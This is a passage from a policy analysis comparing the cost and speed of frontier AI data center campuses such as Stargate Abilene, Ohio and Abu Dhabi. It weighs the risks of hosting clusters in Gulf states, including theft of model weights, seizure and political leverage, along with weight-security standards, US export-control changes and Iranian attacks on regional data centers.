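The first 800 MW can mostly use existing power lines, but the rest needs new lines and the gas plants. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* describes plans for 9.2 GW of gas generation, but only a plant of up to 2 GW is now going through permitting, with construction due to start in early 2027 and the first units due to run in the third quarter of 2028. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) puts the cost of the gas program at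 $33 billion, plus $4.2 billion for transmission. The plants would therefore cost about $3,600 per kilowatt, two-thirds above the 2025 average for combined-cycle projects.

OpenAI pays nothing until completed capacity is available, so someone else must carry the risk for years. Nvidia has taken on much of it. It is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy and guaranteeing the value of the land, power and buildings behind the first 4.25 GW. If OpenAI goes bankrupt or stops paying rent, SB Energy can find another tenant or sell, and Nvidia covers any shortfall below an agreed minimum, up to $105 billion. OpenAI has promised to reimburse Nvidia for any payments, but that promise would be worth little if OpenAI went bankrupt.

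The guarantee's limit works out at about $25 billion per gigawatt of IT power, twice Epoch's estimate for land, buildings and utility connections. Nvidia therefore seems to be covering more than the cost of construction, perhaps because the guarantee also reflects years of interest and rent. The guarantee makes the campus much easier to finance. But if OpenAI collapsed, Nvidia, its main chip supplier, would face losses on the guarantee just as it lost one of its biggest customers.

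### Speed and cost against the rivals

Stargate got a head start in publicity but not in computing. The table compares it with other companies' campuses, using Epoch's dated estimates. The last column gives Epoch's latest estimates, except for the two Fairwater sites, which use its June data.

| Campus | End of October 2025 | End of April 2026 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | 127,000 | 255,000 | 1,019,000 |
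| Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | 280,000 | 560,000 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 300,000 | 690,000 | About 820,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 370,000 | 370,000 | About 740,000 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | None | 450,000 | About 450,000 |

In April, Abilene had the fewest H100-equivalents of the five. If its last two buildings are running, its capacity has since quadrupled and is now the second largest, so any assessment of Stargate's speed depends largely on its date. In June, before most of that growth, Cleanview criticized Stargate as slower and more expensive than its competitors.

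Abilene reached a million H100-equivalents 29 months after land clearing began, and Colossus 2 took 16 months. Both have used on-site gas, so gas turbines alone can't explain the difference. SpaceX owns and runs Colossus 2, whereas Abilene needs a developer, a landlord, a cloud company and a customer to agree, which may have slowed it. Colossus 2 also started nine months later, when the industry had more practice and better chips were available.

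Amazon began building its New Carlisle site at about the same time as Crusoe began building Abilene for Stargate. New Carlisle passed 1 GW of facility power in March 2026, while Abilene probably reached it only around November. Abilene wasn't unusually slow for the industry, though. Among the sites that Epoch AI tracked in 2025, the time from starting construction to 1 GW ranged from one year to 3.6, and Abilene took about 2.4.

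Epoch estimates every site's cost from the same price per gigawatt, so its figures can't show which campus was cheaper. Reported deals put Abilene at $15 billion for the campus and $40 billion for chips, or $67 billion per gigawatt of IT power, compared with Epoch's $38 billion. The campus figure is believable because it comes to about $18 billion per gigawatt, close to the $19.2 billion that Crusoe's chief executive has quoted. The chip figure looks too high. It implies $39,000 for each H100-equivalent, while Aschenbrenner assumed $25,000 for an H100 itself, and computing has become cheaper since. The $40 billion may include servers, networking or chips for other sites.

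The best evidence of a cost penalty is still what Crusoe paid for its buildings and gas plants. OpenAI's other partners are also building their own power plants. Cleanview counts 6.8 GW of such generation across Stargate's developers, more than the peak demand of any American city except New York.

### Private money and federal help

The American government has mostly made announcements about Stargate and, lately, provided land and help with permits, whereas Aschenbrenner expected it to end up running the AI effort. Private companies have raised nearly all of the publicly known money, including $11.6 billion for six of Abilene's eight buildings (RCR Wireless, *Crusoe secures $11.6bn for OpenAI’s Stargate DC in Texas*). The United Arab Emirates was the only government with a fund among the four original investors.

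The federal government did very little to bring about the Abilene site. Work began on private land under President Biden, and Texas quickly issued the air permit. Abilene granted a tax abatement, though Oracle representatives say the city will still collect about $30 million a year.

Private lenders are willing to finance only so much of Stargate. *Brookfield, NextEra To Build $100 Billion AI Hub* (Kimani, 2026) cites a Business Insider report that banks spent more than six months trying to sell $38 billion of construction debt for Stargate campuses in Texas and Wisconsin. Investors didn't want so much debt that depended on one tenant, and the banks had to sell it at a discount. In July the rating agency S&P cut Oracle to one notch above junk because of its data center spending. This is probably the clearest warning that the rest of the program could be hard to finance, since the campuses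 in the table need several times as much money as Abilene did.

The federal role is larger in Ohio. Part of the campus is on Energy Department land, one of 16 federal sites that the department offered for data centers, according to Newsday. Trump unveiled the gas plant in February 2026. In June a federal council accepted the project into FAST-41, a program that coordinates agencies' reviews and publishes a timetable for them. But Nvidia, not the government, is guaranteeing the debt, and the White House has pressed technology companies to supply their own power.

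If OpenAI builds all 8 GW, it will have relied on a public site and a private guarantee, which falls short of the mobilization Aschenbrenner called for. The federal government aims to finish the main environmental reviews in late December 2026, but its timetable can't bind the state. In July, Ohio's environmental agency found the project's water-quality application incomplete and asked for more information about wetlands and endangered species.

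## What a host government could do to a frontier cluster

When American campuses run late, companies have more reason to build in countries that can supply power sooner, above all the Gulf monarchies. Aschenbrenner objects that the host government would control the site. It could steal the model weights and perhaps send them to China. It could seize the data center once the race to AGI became intense, and build and run AGI there itself. Or it could use the threat of either to pressure Washington.

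The United States has kept nuclear bombs in allied countries, including Turkey, for decades, under American guard and with coded locks. So his comparison of a foreign AGI data center to warheads stored abroad doesn't settle where to build, and is mostly an argument about custody. A data center would need its own version of the guards and locks, and weights are harder to guard than bombs because a thief can copy them without removing anything.

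His other comparison is with the 1970s, when the United States depended on Middle Eastern oil and came to regret it. That comparison fits the threat of a cutoff much better than the threat of theft.

### Training, serving and local models

How much a host could gain depends on what the cluster does.

| Cluster abroad | What the host could copy | What the host would gain by seizing it |
|---|---|---|
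| Trains frontier models | Weights at every stage, training code and methods | Chips, and much of what it needs to continue the run |
| Serves frontier models to users | Finished weights | Chips, and a working model that soon dates |
| Runs local or open models | Nothing an American developer needs to keep secret | Chips |

A site that serves a model needs the full weights, so Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* calls for the same intense security there as at training sites. Serving sites are also the hardest to keep in the home country. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, point out in *The Compute Coalition* that many countries' privacy and data laws require some computing to happen inside their borders. Some future services, such as industrial robots, may also need a data center nearby.

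This weakens the case for a compromise that IFP discussed in October 2024. IFP estimated that AI could need more than 130 GW of extra power worldwide by 2030, while American generation would grow by only 30 GW. It suggested that policymakers might reserve American power for training and let companies serve users from abroad. That would keep the training methods at home, but copies of the finished weights would still go overseas.

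### Copying the weights

Unlike a remote hacker, a host government can send its security services into the building, pressure local staff, and inspect equipment on its way in. Aschenbrenner notes that physical access also makes side-channel attacks easier. In these attacks, an attacker infers secrets from physical signals such as the hardware's power use or electromagnetic emissions.

The thief would gain a model that cost its developer billions of dollars and that takes far fewer chips to run than to train. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that whoever holds the weights could strip out the safeguards and pass the model on. One theft would close the gap with the leader, but the leader would still have more chips, so the gap should reopen unless the thefts continue. The exception is Aschenbrenner's worst case, in which China steals a model able to do AI research just as such models begin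 to speed up progress, when a head start of a few months might decide the outcome.

The size of a model's weights at least makes them harder to steal. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls weights "uniquely defensible" because they run to terabytes, so nobody can memorise them and sending them out unnoticed is difficult. The 72-trillion-parameter model in Epoch AI's training example has 1.15 petabits of weights. Sending them out would take more than three and a half years if the site's outgoing connection were limited to 10 megabits a second. A 2-trillion-parameter model would take 37 days.

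A slow connection doesn't stop anyone who can carry the equipment out of the building, so the model weights on it also have to be encrypted. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with AI companies on defending models against states, published a draft standard in March 2026 with input from security chiefs at OpenAI and Anthropic. In its design the weights arrive encrypted, only the AI chip itself can decrypt them, and the chip encrypts them again before anything leaves it. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) write in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that current chips fall short of this. Nvidia's Blackwell generation relies on a separate processor for part of the protection, and chipmakers don't design against physical attacks. That gap is a serious weakness where the host government could replace the guards, though it matters fairly little where the building's owner controls them.

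A developer's surest safeguard is to keep its best weights out of riskier countries. It could train at home and serve only older or smaller models from those countries, which would limit any loss to models that rivals may soon match anyway. But customers abroad would get a worse product and might buy from someone else.

### Seizing the site

A host government could seize a data center by force or court order, but it would then need electricity, engineers, spare parts and software to run it. It already has the electricity. Engineers may be harder to find, at least in the Emirates. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) cites a report that only about 15 percent of the country's AI workforce was educated there, while nearly 70 percent of the American AI workforce was educated in the United States. Many of the foreign workers in the Emirates could leave.

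Without American parts, the cluster would lose working chips slowly. Google's simulation of large training runs assumed that each chip fails about once a year. If one failure in ten needed a part the host couldn't get, which is only a guess, about three-quarters of the chips would still work after three years. More would work if technicians stripped dead machines for parts.

A seized cluster would quickly become obsolete. The computing capacity of the world's largest site has been growing 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a cluster that was the largest when seized would have less than a third of the leader's capacity after one year and about a tenth after two. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a model running in a local data center also falls behind unless its developer keeps updating it. If the host had seized only a site for serving models, it would also lack the code and know-how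 to train a successor.

A seized cluster would probably be useful for only a year or two. That limit is somewhat reassuring if AI develops gradually, but much less so if a few months could be decisive, as Aschenbrenner thinks.

The host might also let China use the chips. The National (2025) quotes an estimate by Lennart Heim of RAND that the 5 GW campus planned in Abu Dhabi could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips. Each B200 is equivalent to at least two H100s, so 2.5 million would equal at least 5 million H100s. The Institute for Progress expects Chinese developers to have access to the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s at the end of 2026. If China had the whole campus today, its computing power would double and the American lead would shrink by almost four months, assuming computing power grows by one order of magnitude a year. The campus is still much smaller than that, and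 China's own supply will have grown by the time it reaches full size.

Three safeguards could make seizure less attractive. The simplest is to hold the encryption keys outside the country. If the operator refused to release them after a seizure, the host would lose access to the weights as soon as the machines restarted, though it would still have the chips.

Another safeguard is a way to disable the chips remotely or lock them to one location. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that this would concentrate control in a few chip-producing states, above all the United States. A host has good reason to resist buying chips that Washington could switch off. Attackers would also target any such switch.

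The third safeguard is to have an American company run the site. A state can claim authority over its own companies abroad as well as over its territory, so Washington can give orders to an American operator in Abu Dhabi. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 data center projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of them, but 48 percent by investment value, and 56 percent by value among projects with AI uses. These figures are rough, because more than a third of the total value had no identified operator and data collection ended in 2024, before the largest Gulf deals.

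An American operator can stop Chinese customers from renting the chips and can report what happens at the site, but it can't do much once the host government's soldiers are in the building. Making a foreign company legally American has the same limit. In July 2026 the Commerce Department gave two Emirati AI companies until April 2027 to become American companies or reapply for approval (Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026)). If they became American, Washington would gain legal authority over them, but their data centers in the Emirates would stay there.

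The strongest protection against seizure may be political. The Gulf monarchies rely on the United States for much of their defence, and one that seized a cluster would lose that support along with any future chips. But a ruler who expected AGI to be as decisive as Aschenbrenner does might accept those losses.

### Leverage without force

To use a cluster as leverage, a host government only has to be able to interrupt it, which it can do through the power supply, permits or visas. In return for keeping the cluster running, it might want chips, weapons, or American silence about its conduct. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare a large host to OPEC members in the oil market. They think a host that could credibly take even a single-digit percentage of the world's computing capacity offline could probably do real damage.

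Those costs would fall mainly on customers. At tenfold growth a year, losing 5 percent of American computing power would shorten the country's lead by only about eight days, and losing 20 percent would shorten it by about five weeks. A cutoff would do more harm if a developer's only cluster big enough for its next model were abroad. It would stop that model, and a replacement could take more than a year to build, as Colossus 2 and Abilene did.

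Oil producers had more leverage over the United States in the 1970s than governments that host AI clusters have now. The United States hosts about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters, whereas by the 1970s it was importing a large part of its oil. Oil producers also didn't need their customers' permission to keep pumping, while a Gulf data center needs a new generation of American chips every few years. That gives Washington leverage too, at least for as long as it is willing to withhold the chips.

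The comparison with the 1970s would fit much better if American companies put a large part of their capacity in one region. Limiting any one country's share and keeping the largest training runs out of the region would remove most of this danger without a ban on building there.

### The case for building in partner states

People who favor building in the Gulf point first to its energy and money. After President Trump's visit there in May 2025, SemiAnalysis expected the Gulf to drive AI infrastructure worldwide because capital, energy and policy were aligned, and it forecast more than 6 GW of data centers in the region by 2030 (SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East*). Microsoft had already invested $1.5 billion in G42, the leading Emirati AI company, in April 2024.

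They also argue that if American companies equip the Gulf, its governments and businesses will run on American technology and keep needing American chips. If Washington refuses, they say, Gulf buyers may turn to China's Huawei. The New Lines Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, describes the American government as pressing for more data centers built with American technology.

When the Commerce Department loosened controls on chip exports to the Emirates in July 2026, it cited more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, an Emirati system for controlling sensitive exports, and decades of military cooperation, including against Iran. An American export control officer in the country watches for traders trying to divert chips.

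By May 2025 national security officials and critics of China in both parties were objecting to the Gulf deals, while technology executives supported them, according to The Cipher Brief. The objectors feared that China would gain access to the chips through the Gulf. Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025) quotes an analyst who predicted that the Gulf states would always hedge instead of picking a side. In July 2025 Anthropic argued for building domestically.

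Just Security published the most specific criticism of the 2026 rule. Earlier export licences had carried conditions that limited China's remote access to Emirati data centers. The rule let approved companies buy without a licence, so those conditions lapsed. According to the article, model weights will also be harder to protect, because the American government can now see less of what happens at the sites and has less legal authority there. Two of the article's writers also worked on the Carnegie paper, so the two sources are not independent.

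Cheap power is only a small part of the Emirates' advantage over the United States as a place to build data centers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a 100 MW data center in ten countries and ranked the Emirates first, ahead of the United States by 3.5 percent of the project's lifetime value. Most of that advantage came from speed, since the data center would start operating in 22 months in the Emirates and 24 in the United States. Cheap power mattered much less because electricity costs were under 5 percent of revenue in their model. They left out the war with Iran, and a six-month delay in the Emirates with higher costs would be enough to put the United States ahead.

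The Gulf countries together generated just over 800 TWh of electricity in 2023, less than the 876 TWh that Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar, 100 GW cluster would use in a year. They could supply a 10 GW cluster with about a tenth of their electricity, which is a serious but feasible commitment. To host the 100 GW cluster, they would have to roughly double their output.

Gulf investors can fund projects outside the Gulf. MGX, the Emirati fund that helped launch Stargate, is also backing a project in France costing more than $30 billion.

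The fear that the Gulf would turn to China seems overstated, given how few chips China has. The Institute for Progress estimates that Huawei will make the equivalent of at most 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips this year. At that rate, Huawei would need more than a decade to fill the planned Abu Dhabi campus, and China's own developers want those chips. The fear will become more plausible as Huawei's output grows, and it is already more plausible for Chinese models and cloud services than for chips.

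The host's dependence on American supply is the best of the arguments, but it holds only while the United States keeps some control over that supply. The United States gave up part of that control in the 2026 rule. Just Security says the Emirates made no new security commitments in return, while Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026) reports that they reaffirmed a promise to match their data centers with investment in American ones.

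Phillips-Robins and colleagues accept that the United States should work with the Gulf but want it to rely mainly on democracies, such as Canada for its hydropower and Australia for its sun. Aschenbrenner's siting rule allows this, but some democracies would be slow. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model, Finland and Canada are nearly as fast as the United States, but Germany and South Korea take 40 months or more.

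### Does American soil remove the dangers?

Building at home removes the danger that a foreign government will seize the site or cut it off, but it only reduces the danger of theft. IFP gives the best reasons to expect some reduction: American intelligence agencies have more resources than those of other countries, they can respond to attacks on domestic sites, and the United States is better able to deter attackers.

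AI companies are vulnerable to theft and sabotage even without a foreign host. Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details of its technology. The company didn't tell the authorities because it thought the hacker was acting alone. In March 2024 prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI secrets while working with two Chinese companies. An April 2025 report by Gladstone AI, a consultancy with unusual access to AI laboratories, described attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyse a data center, and Chinese-made parts that could give attackers access (War on the Rocks (2025)).

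Security is usually measured by the five levels that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They range from SL1, at which a developer can stop amateurs with up to $1,000 to spend, to SL5, at which it could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, with a budget of up to $1 billion. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3. That was one expert's informal judgment, but Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force and talks to the companies.

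The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its draft standard concentrates on what takes longest to prepare, such as buildings and chip features. Many of the clusters due in 2028 are already under construction. IAPS concluded that data centers weren't on track to resist the most capable states, and that sites outside the West would be especially vulnerable.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) found that developers could already use proven technology to build SL5 sites for running finished models. These sites would have limited outside connections, fixed software and very restricted access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would be poorly suited to serving millions of ordinary customers, and they don't solve the security problem for training.

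Security may even conflict with the best way to avoid foreign sites, which is for a developer short of power to spread a training run over several American campuses. The draft standard would require each group of machines that handles weights to stay inside one building, and would limit how fast data can leave it. A link fast enough for training would make that limit ineffective. At 10 terabits per second, roughly what Google's newest method would need in the two-campus example, someone could copy the whole 72-trillion-parameter model out in about two minutes. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether encryption can make such links safe against a state. If it can't, they suggest that sites might exchange updates once a day on encrypted drives. Strict security would then favor very large single campuses, which are the hardest to power in the United States and one of the Gulf's main attractions.

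A cluster's location does not protect the ideas behind a model or stop others from distilling it. Aschenbrenner calls these ideas algorithmic secrets and thinks American developers' advantage in them could be worth 10 to 100 times as much computing power. If effective computing power grows tenfold a year, that is 12 to 24 months, as much as the whole lead he wants. The secrets can be a few lines of code or something an engineer mentions at a party in San Francisco. In another RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consider them far harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

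By Aschenbrenner's own numbers, security at American offices is at least as urgent as keeping clusters out of the Gulf. He would probably agree, since he called for both, but only the Gulf argument has become familiar in foreign policy.

### Gulf money in American data centers

Emirati investors already have a stake in American sites. MGX is part of Stargate, and in September 2024 it joined Microsoft, BlackRock and Global Infrastructure Partners in a fund that could invest up to $100 billion in AI data centers and the power to run them, according to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*.

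A foreign shareholder can vote, ask for information and decline to invest again, but has no guards at the site and no reason to be near the machines. Its investment poses little risk to the weights as long as an American company runs the site and the investor has no access to it. The federal government can also review foreign investments on security grounds and block them or order a sale.

The investment matters more as a source of influence in Washington. The Commerce Department tied Emirati access to chips to matching investment in American AI infrastructure, and it stated in its 2026 rule that it intends to review MGX's own applications favorably. Just Security reports that export approvals in November 2025 came after the Emirates' national security adviser had paid about $500 million for part of a cryptocurrency business that relatives of Trump and of his Middle East envoy had started.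 The timing doesn't show that the purchase caused the approvals, but the purchase is the kind of influence Aschenbrenner feared, and it didn't require a cluster in the Gulf.

American developers may need Gulf money more in a few years than they do now. If the largest cluster of 2030 costs about half a trillion dollars, few investors will be able to pay for a large part of it, and several of those few are Gulf governments.

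## The Gulf partnerships and the Iran war

In 2024 Aschenbrenner mentioned a rumoured cluster in Kuwait that would have been almost as large as the biggest site in the world today. Nothing seems to have come of it. Epoch AI's list of large AI data centers includes no site in Kuwait, though its coverage outside the United States is less certain. Companies did start a Gulf project in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates. By the spring of 2026 Iran was threatening to attack it, a danger Aschenbrenner hadn't listed.

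### From a worldwide rule to a deal with one country

The Biden administration tried to set one worldwide policy with its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have sorted countries into tiers and required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere. According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, the rule also contained the first export controls on AI model weights. These controls directly addressed Aschenbrenner's worry about theft, since they would have given the US government a say in where the best American models could go.

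Companies never had to comply with the rule, because the Commerce Department announced its withdrawal on 13 May 2025, two days before the requirements were due to start. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argues that the rule would have stifled American innovation. The department planned a replacement, but Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export controls, told Congress in July 2026 that the department had given up on the plan. The department formally deleted most of the rule, including the controls on weights, only on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

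On the day the rule would have taken effect, President Trump announced a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. The US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such project outside the United States. Work would begin with a 1 GW data center, and the Emirati company G42 would lead the consortium. The UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1* says the two governments would jointly regulate access to the computing power and reserve it for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. In return, Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reports, the Emirates agreed to cut their AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centers.

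Press reports at the time described a draft agreement to let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and most of the rest to American companies. The number was never official. At that rate, it would take five years to fill the campus with the 2.5 million chips that Lennart Heim estimated it could hold.

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said that a security agreement and inspections could easily keep the chips out of China. He argued, in The National's paraphrase, that AI hardware was too bulky to smuggle like "diamonds in a briefcase". His argument is a decent answer to the fear of smuggling, because inspectors can count server racks. It doesn't help much with Chinese customers renting the chips remotely or with someone copying a model, since neither requires moving hardware.

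### What Washington licensed and what arrived

The first big approval for G42 took another six months. On 19 November 2025, the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorized G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements. G42 (2025) welcomed the decision as the move from planning to deployment.

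Each of these chips is equivalent to about two and a half H100s, so G42's approval covered nearly 90,000 H100-equivalents. That was about a third of G42's yearly share under the reported quota, and about a third of what Epoch expects the campus's first phase to hold. Filling even the first phase therefore required more approvals, either for G42 or for its American partners.

G42 also offered a monitoring system. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes a pilot that uses cryptography to track every workload on G42's cluster and lets American officials check in real time who is using it. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, has praised it as a voluntary step. If the system works as described, it would be quite good at catching a Chinese company that rents chips through a front. It would offer much less protection against the Emirati government, which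 could switch off the monitoring or take the machines.

The first chips had arrived by 9 May 2026, a year after the agreement. Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026) reports that the Emirati ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced the delivery and said more were on the way. Neither he nor the embassy's account of the partnership gave a number. The only official figure for comparison is the cap of 35,000 on purchases in G42's licence.

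Since July 2026, the Commerce Department has let approved buyers import as many chips as they like into the Emirates without a licence. The Federal Register notice lists these buyers as the Emirati government, G42, its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The government's approval covers its armed forces but not state-owned companies. Anyone else in the Emirates still needs a licence.

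The notice cites Emirati help during "Operation Epic Fury". *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips* (Freifeld, 2026) identifies the operation as the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February. *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that the Emirates had carried out dozens of airstrikes on Iran, shot down hundreds of missiles and helped keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz. It also reports that Emirati officials went directly to the White House after the war started to ask for the change.

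Officials in the Commerce Department had advised against easing the controls the year before. According to Mail.ru's Russian summary of a Politico report, they warned that G42 relied on insecure systems that outsiders might get into and used equipment and services from China's Huawei. Their superiors, including Kessler, disregarded the warnings. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute told the Journal that a good partner against Iran isn't necessarily able to keep a data center secure. That seems right, because fighting alongside the United States is some evidence that the Emirates wouldn't seize an American cluster, but almost no evidence about whether Chinese spies could get into one.

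The rule also renewed suspicions about the Emirati purchase of 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the Emirati national security adviser, led the purchase and also controls G42. Trump has reported receiving $263 million from the sale. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) adds that the Emirati fund MGX used World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment. The White House denies any conflict of interest. Kessler told a House committee that he hadn't discussed chips for the Emirates with the Trump family or World Liberty's executives.

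In November the department introduced a worldwide control on renting advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Suppliers now need a licence to provide chips to any data center that they know will supply Chinese companies with computing power equivalent to more than about 760 H100s. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also cover chips already installed, if the owner starts using them this way. It should apply to G42 as well, because the July rule left restrictions of this kind in force even for approved buyers. But exporters will depend heavily on the data centers' own records of their customers.

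### Whether G42 becomes American

G42 and Core42 will lose their approvals on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or get a renewal. The rule doesn't define what becoming an American company means. Export-control lawyers told EnterpriseAM (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026) that they had never seen such a condition. G42 could register in an American state, sell a majority stake to American investors, or put its most sensitive business under a separate American board. The Journal reported that Emirati officials have indicated they plan a sale to mostly American owners. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake.

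G42 would lose one of its main attractions if it were sold to American owners. It sells "sovereign AI", meaning that governments in the Middle East and Africa can use its data centers while keeping legal control of their data. American law allows police with a warrant to obtain data that American companies hold anywhere in the world, so G42 could no longer promise that control.

The Emirates also have ways to resist. Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake own part of G42 and have influence in Washington, and Emirati funds have invested in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. American military bases in the country have become more important since the war began. Washington may never enforce the clause, and EnterpriseAM suggests it could be there mainly as a bargaining tool for the administration.

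### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia has far fewer chips than its plans require. The Saudi company Humain said in 2025 that its projects would use about 600,000 Nvidia chips, according to *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE’s G42*, on the news aggregator Particle.news. Its U.S. export licence that November covered about 6 percent of that number. Humain named xAI as the first customer for a data center of roughly 500 MW.

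*مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (Al-Eqtisadiah, September 2026) reported that Humain still intended to build more than 6 GW despite the war and was trying to raise an initial $2.5 billion. At Epoch's price of about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, 6 GW would cost about $180 billion, so the initial $2.5 billion would cover a little over 1 percent.

Qatar has made less progress. Its state AI company, Qai, formed a $20 billion venture with the Canadian investor Brookfield in December 2025. At the same price, that sum would buy about two-thirds of a gigawatt. Epoch lists no site in either country.

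The July rule didn't cover Saudi Arabia or Qatar, so both still need American licences for advanced chips. Morgan Lewis expects Washington to use the Emirati arrangement as a template if it decides to give other Gulf states similar treatment.

### Stargate UAE against the American sites

The first part of the Abu Dhabi campus is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI for about $30 billion. That is close to Epoch's usual price for 1 GW, so the budget probably includes little for wartime protection. The schedule has held up fairly well. In May 2025, Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba said the first 200 MW would come in 2026 (*Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*). By October 2026 that phase was nearly finished, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*. The embassy's account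 gives 500 MW for 2026, but the ambassador, Reuters and G42's plans all point to 200 MW.

Epoch estimated in June that the site would have 250,000 H100-equivalents at the start of December 2026 and 2 million at the start of 2028. The table compares these projections with the largest American site at each date.

| | Stargate UAE | Largest American site | American site's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
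| December 2026 | 250,000 | Colossus 2, 1,475,000 | 6 times |
| Early 2028 | 2 million | Meta's Hyperion, about 4 million (projected) | 2 times |

The December figure is about what the largest American site had in the spring of 2025, so Stargate UAE is starting more than a year and a half behind. By early 2028 it would be only a few months behind, partly because Epoch expects American growth to pause in 2027. But this would require an eightfold expansion in 13 months, whereas Colossus 2, which SpaceX built unusually quickly, took about a year to grow fivefold. The 2028 projection also predates the news that the Emirates were redesigning the campus because of the war.

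### Training or serving

In the statements cited here, the companies and the Emirati government describe the site as a place to run finished models for users and do not mention training. Larry Ellison of Oracle, another partner, has said the completed cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. Al Otaiba said the whole campus could serve about half the world's population. In October, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, described AI services as a possible export business, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

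The first 200 MW would be big enough for training, though. Epoch expected it to have about as much computing power this month as Abilene had when OpenAI did at least part of GPT-5.5's training there. OpenAI has little reason to train in Abu Dhabi now that Abilene has about a million H100-equivalents. The choice may be harder in early 2028, when Stargate UAE could have twice Abilene's capacity. It might be the largest site OpenAI has to itself for a few months, until the new campuses in Texas and New Mexico fill up.

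Even if the Abu Dhabi data center only served models, it would hold their finished weights. Ellison's promise of the most advanced models suggests that OpenAI doesn't plan to hold back its best ones.

### The strikes and the redesign

After the United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March these attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months later, according to Reuters.

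In April, Iran's armed forces released a video warning that Stargate UAE was a potential target. It included a map of the supposed site with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, outside Abu Dhabi. The base hosts American troops, and Iran has attacked it during the war. American soldiers nearby might deter a host government from seizing a cluster, but they also make the area a target.

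Reuters reported on 11 September that the Emirates were quietly revising the plan for the campus. Its six sources included an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. Four of them said the project would now probably become a network of data centers across the country instead of a single 26-square-kilometre campus. Officials were considering putting some buildings underground, and facilities for the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains in the north and northeast. The new design also includes missile and drone interceptors and jamming equipment, and probably blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling.

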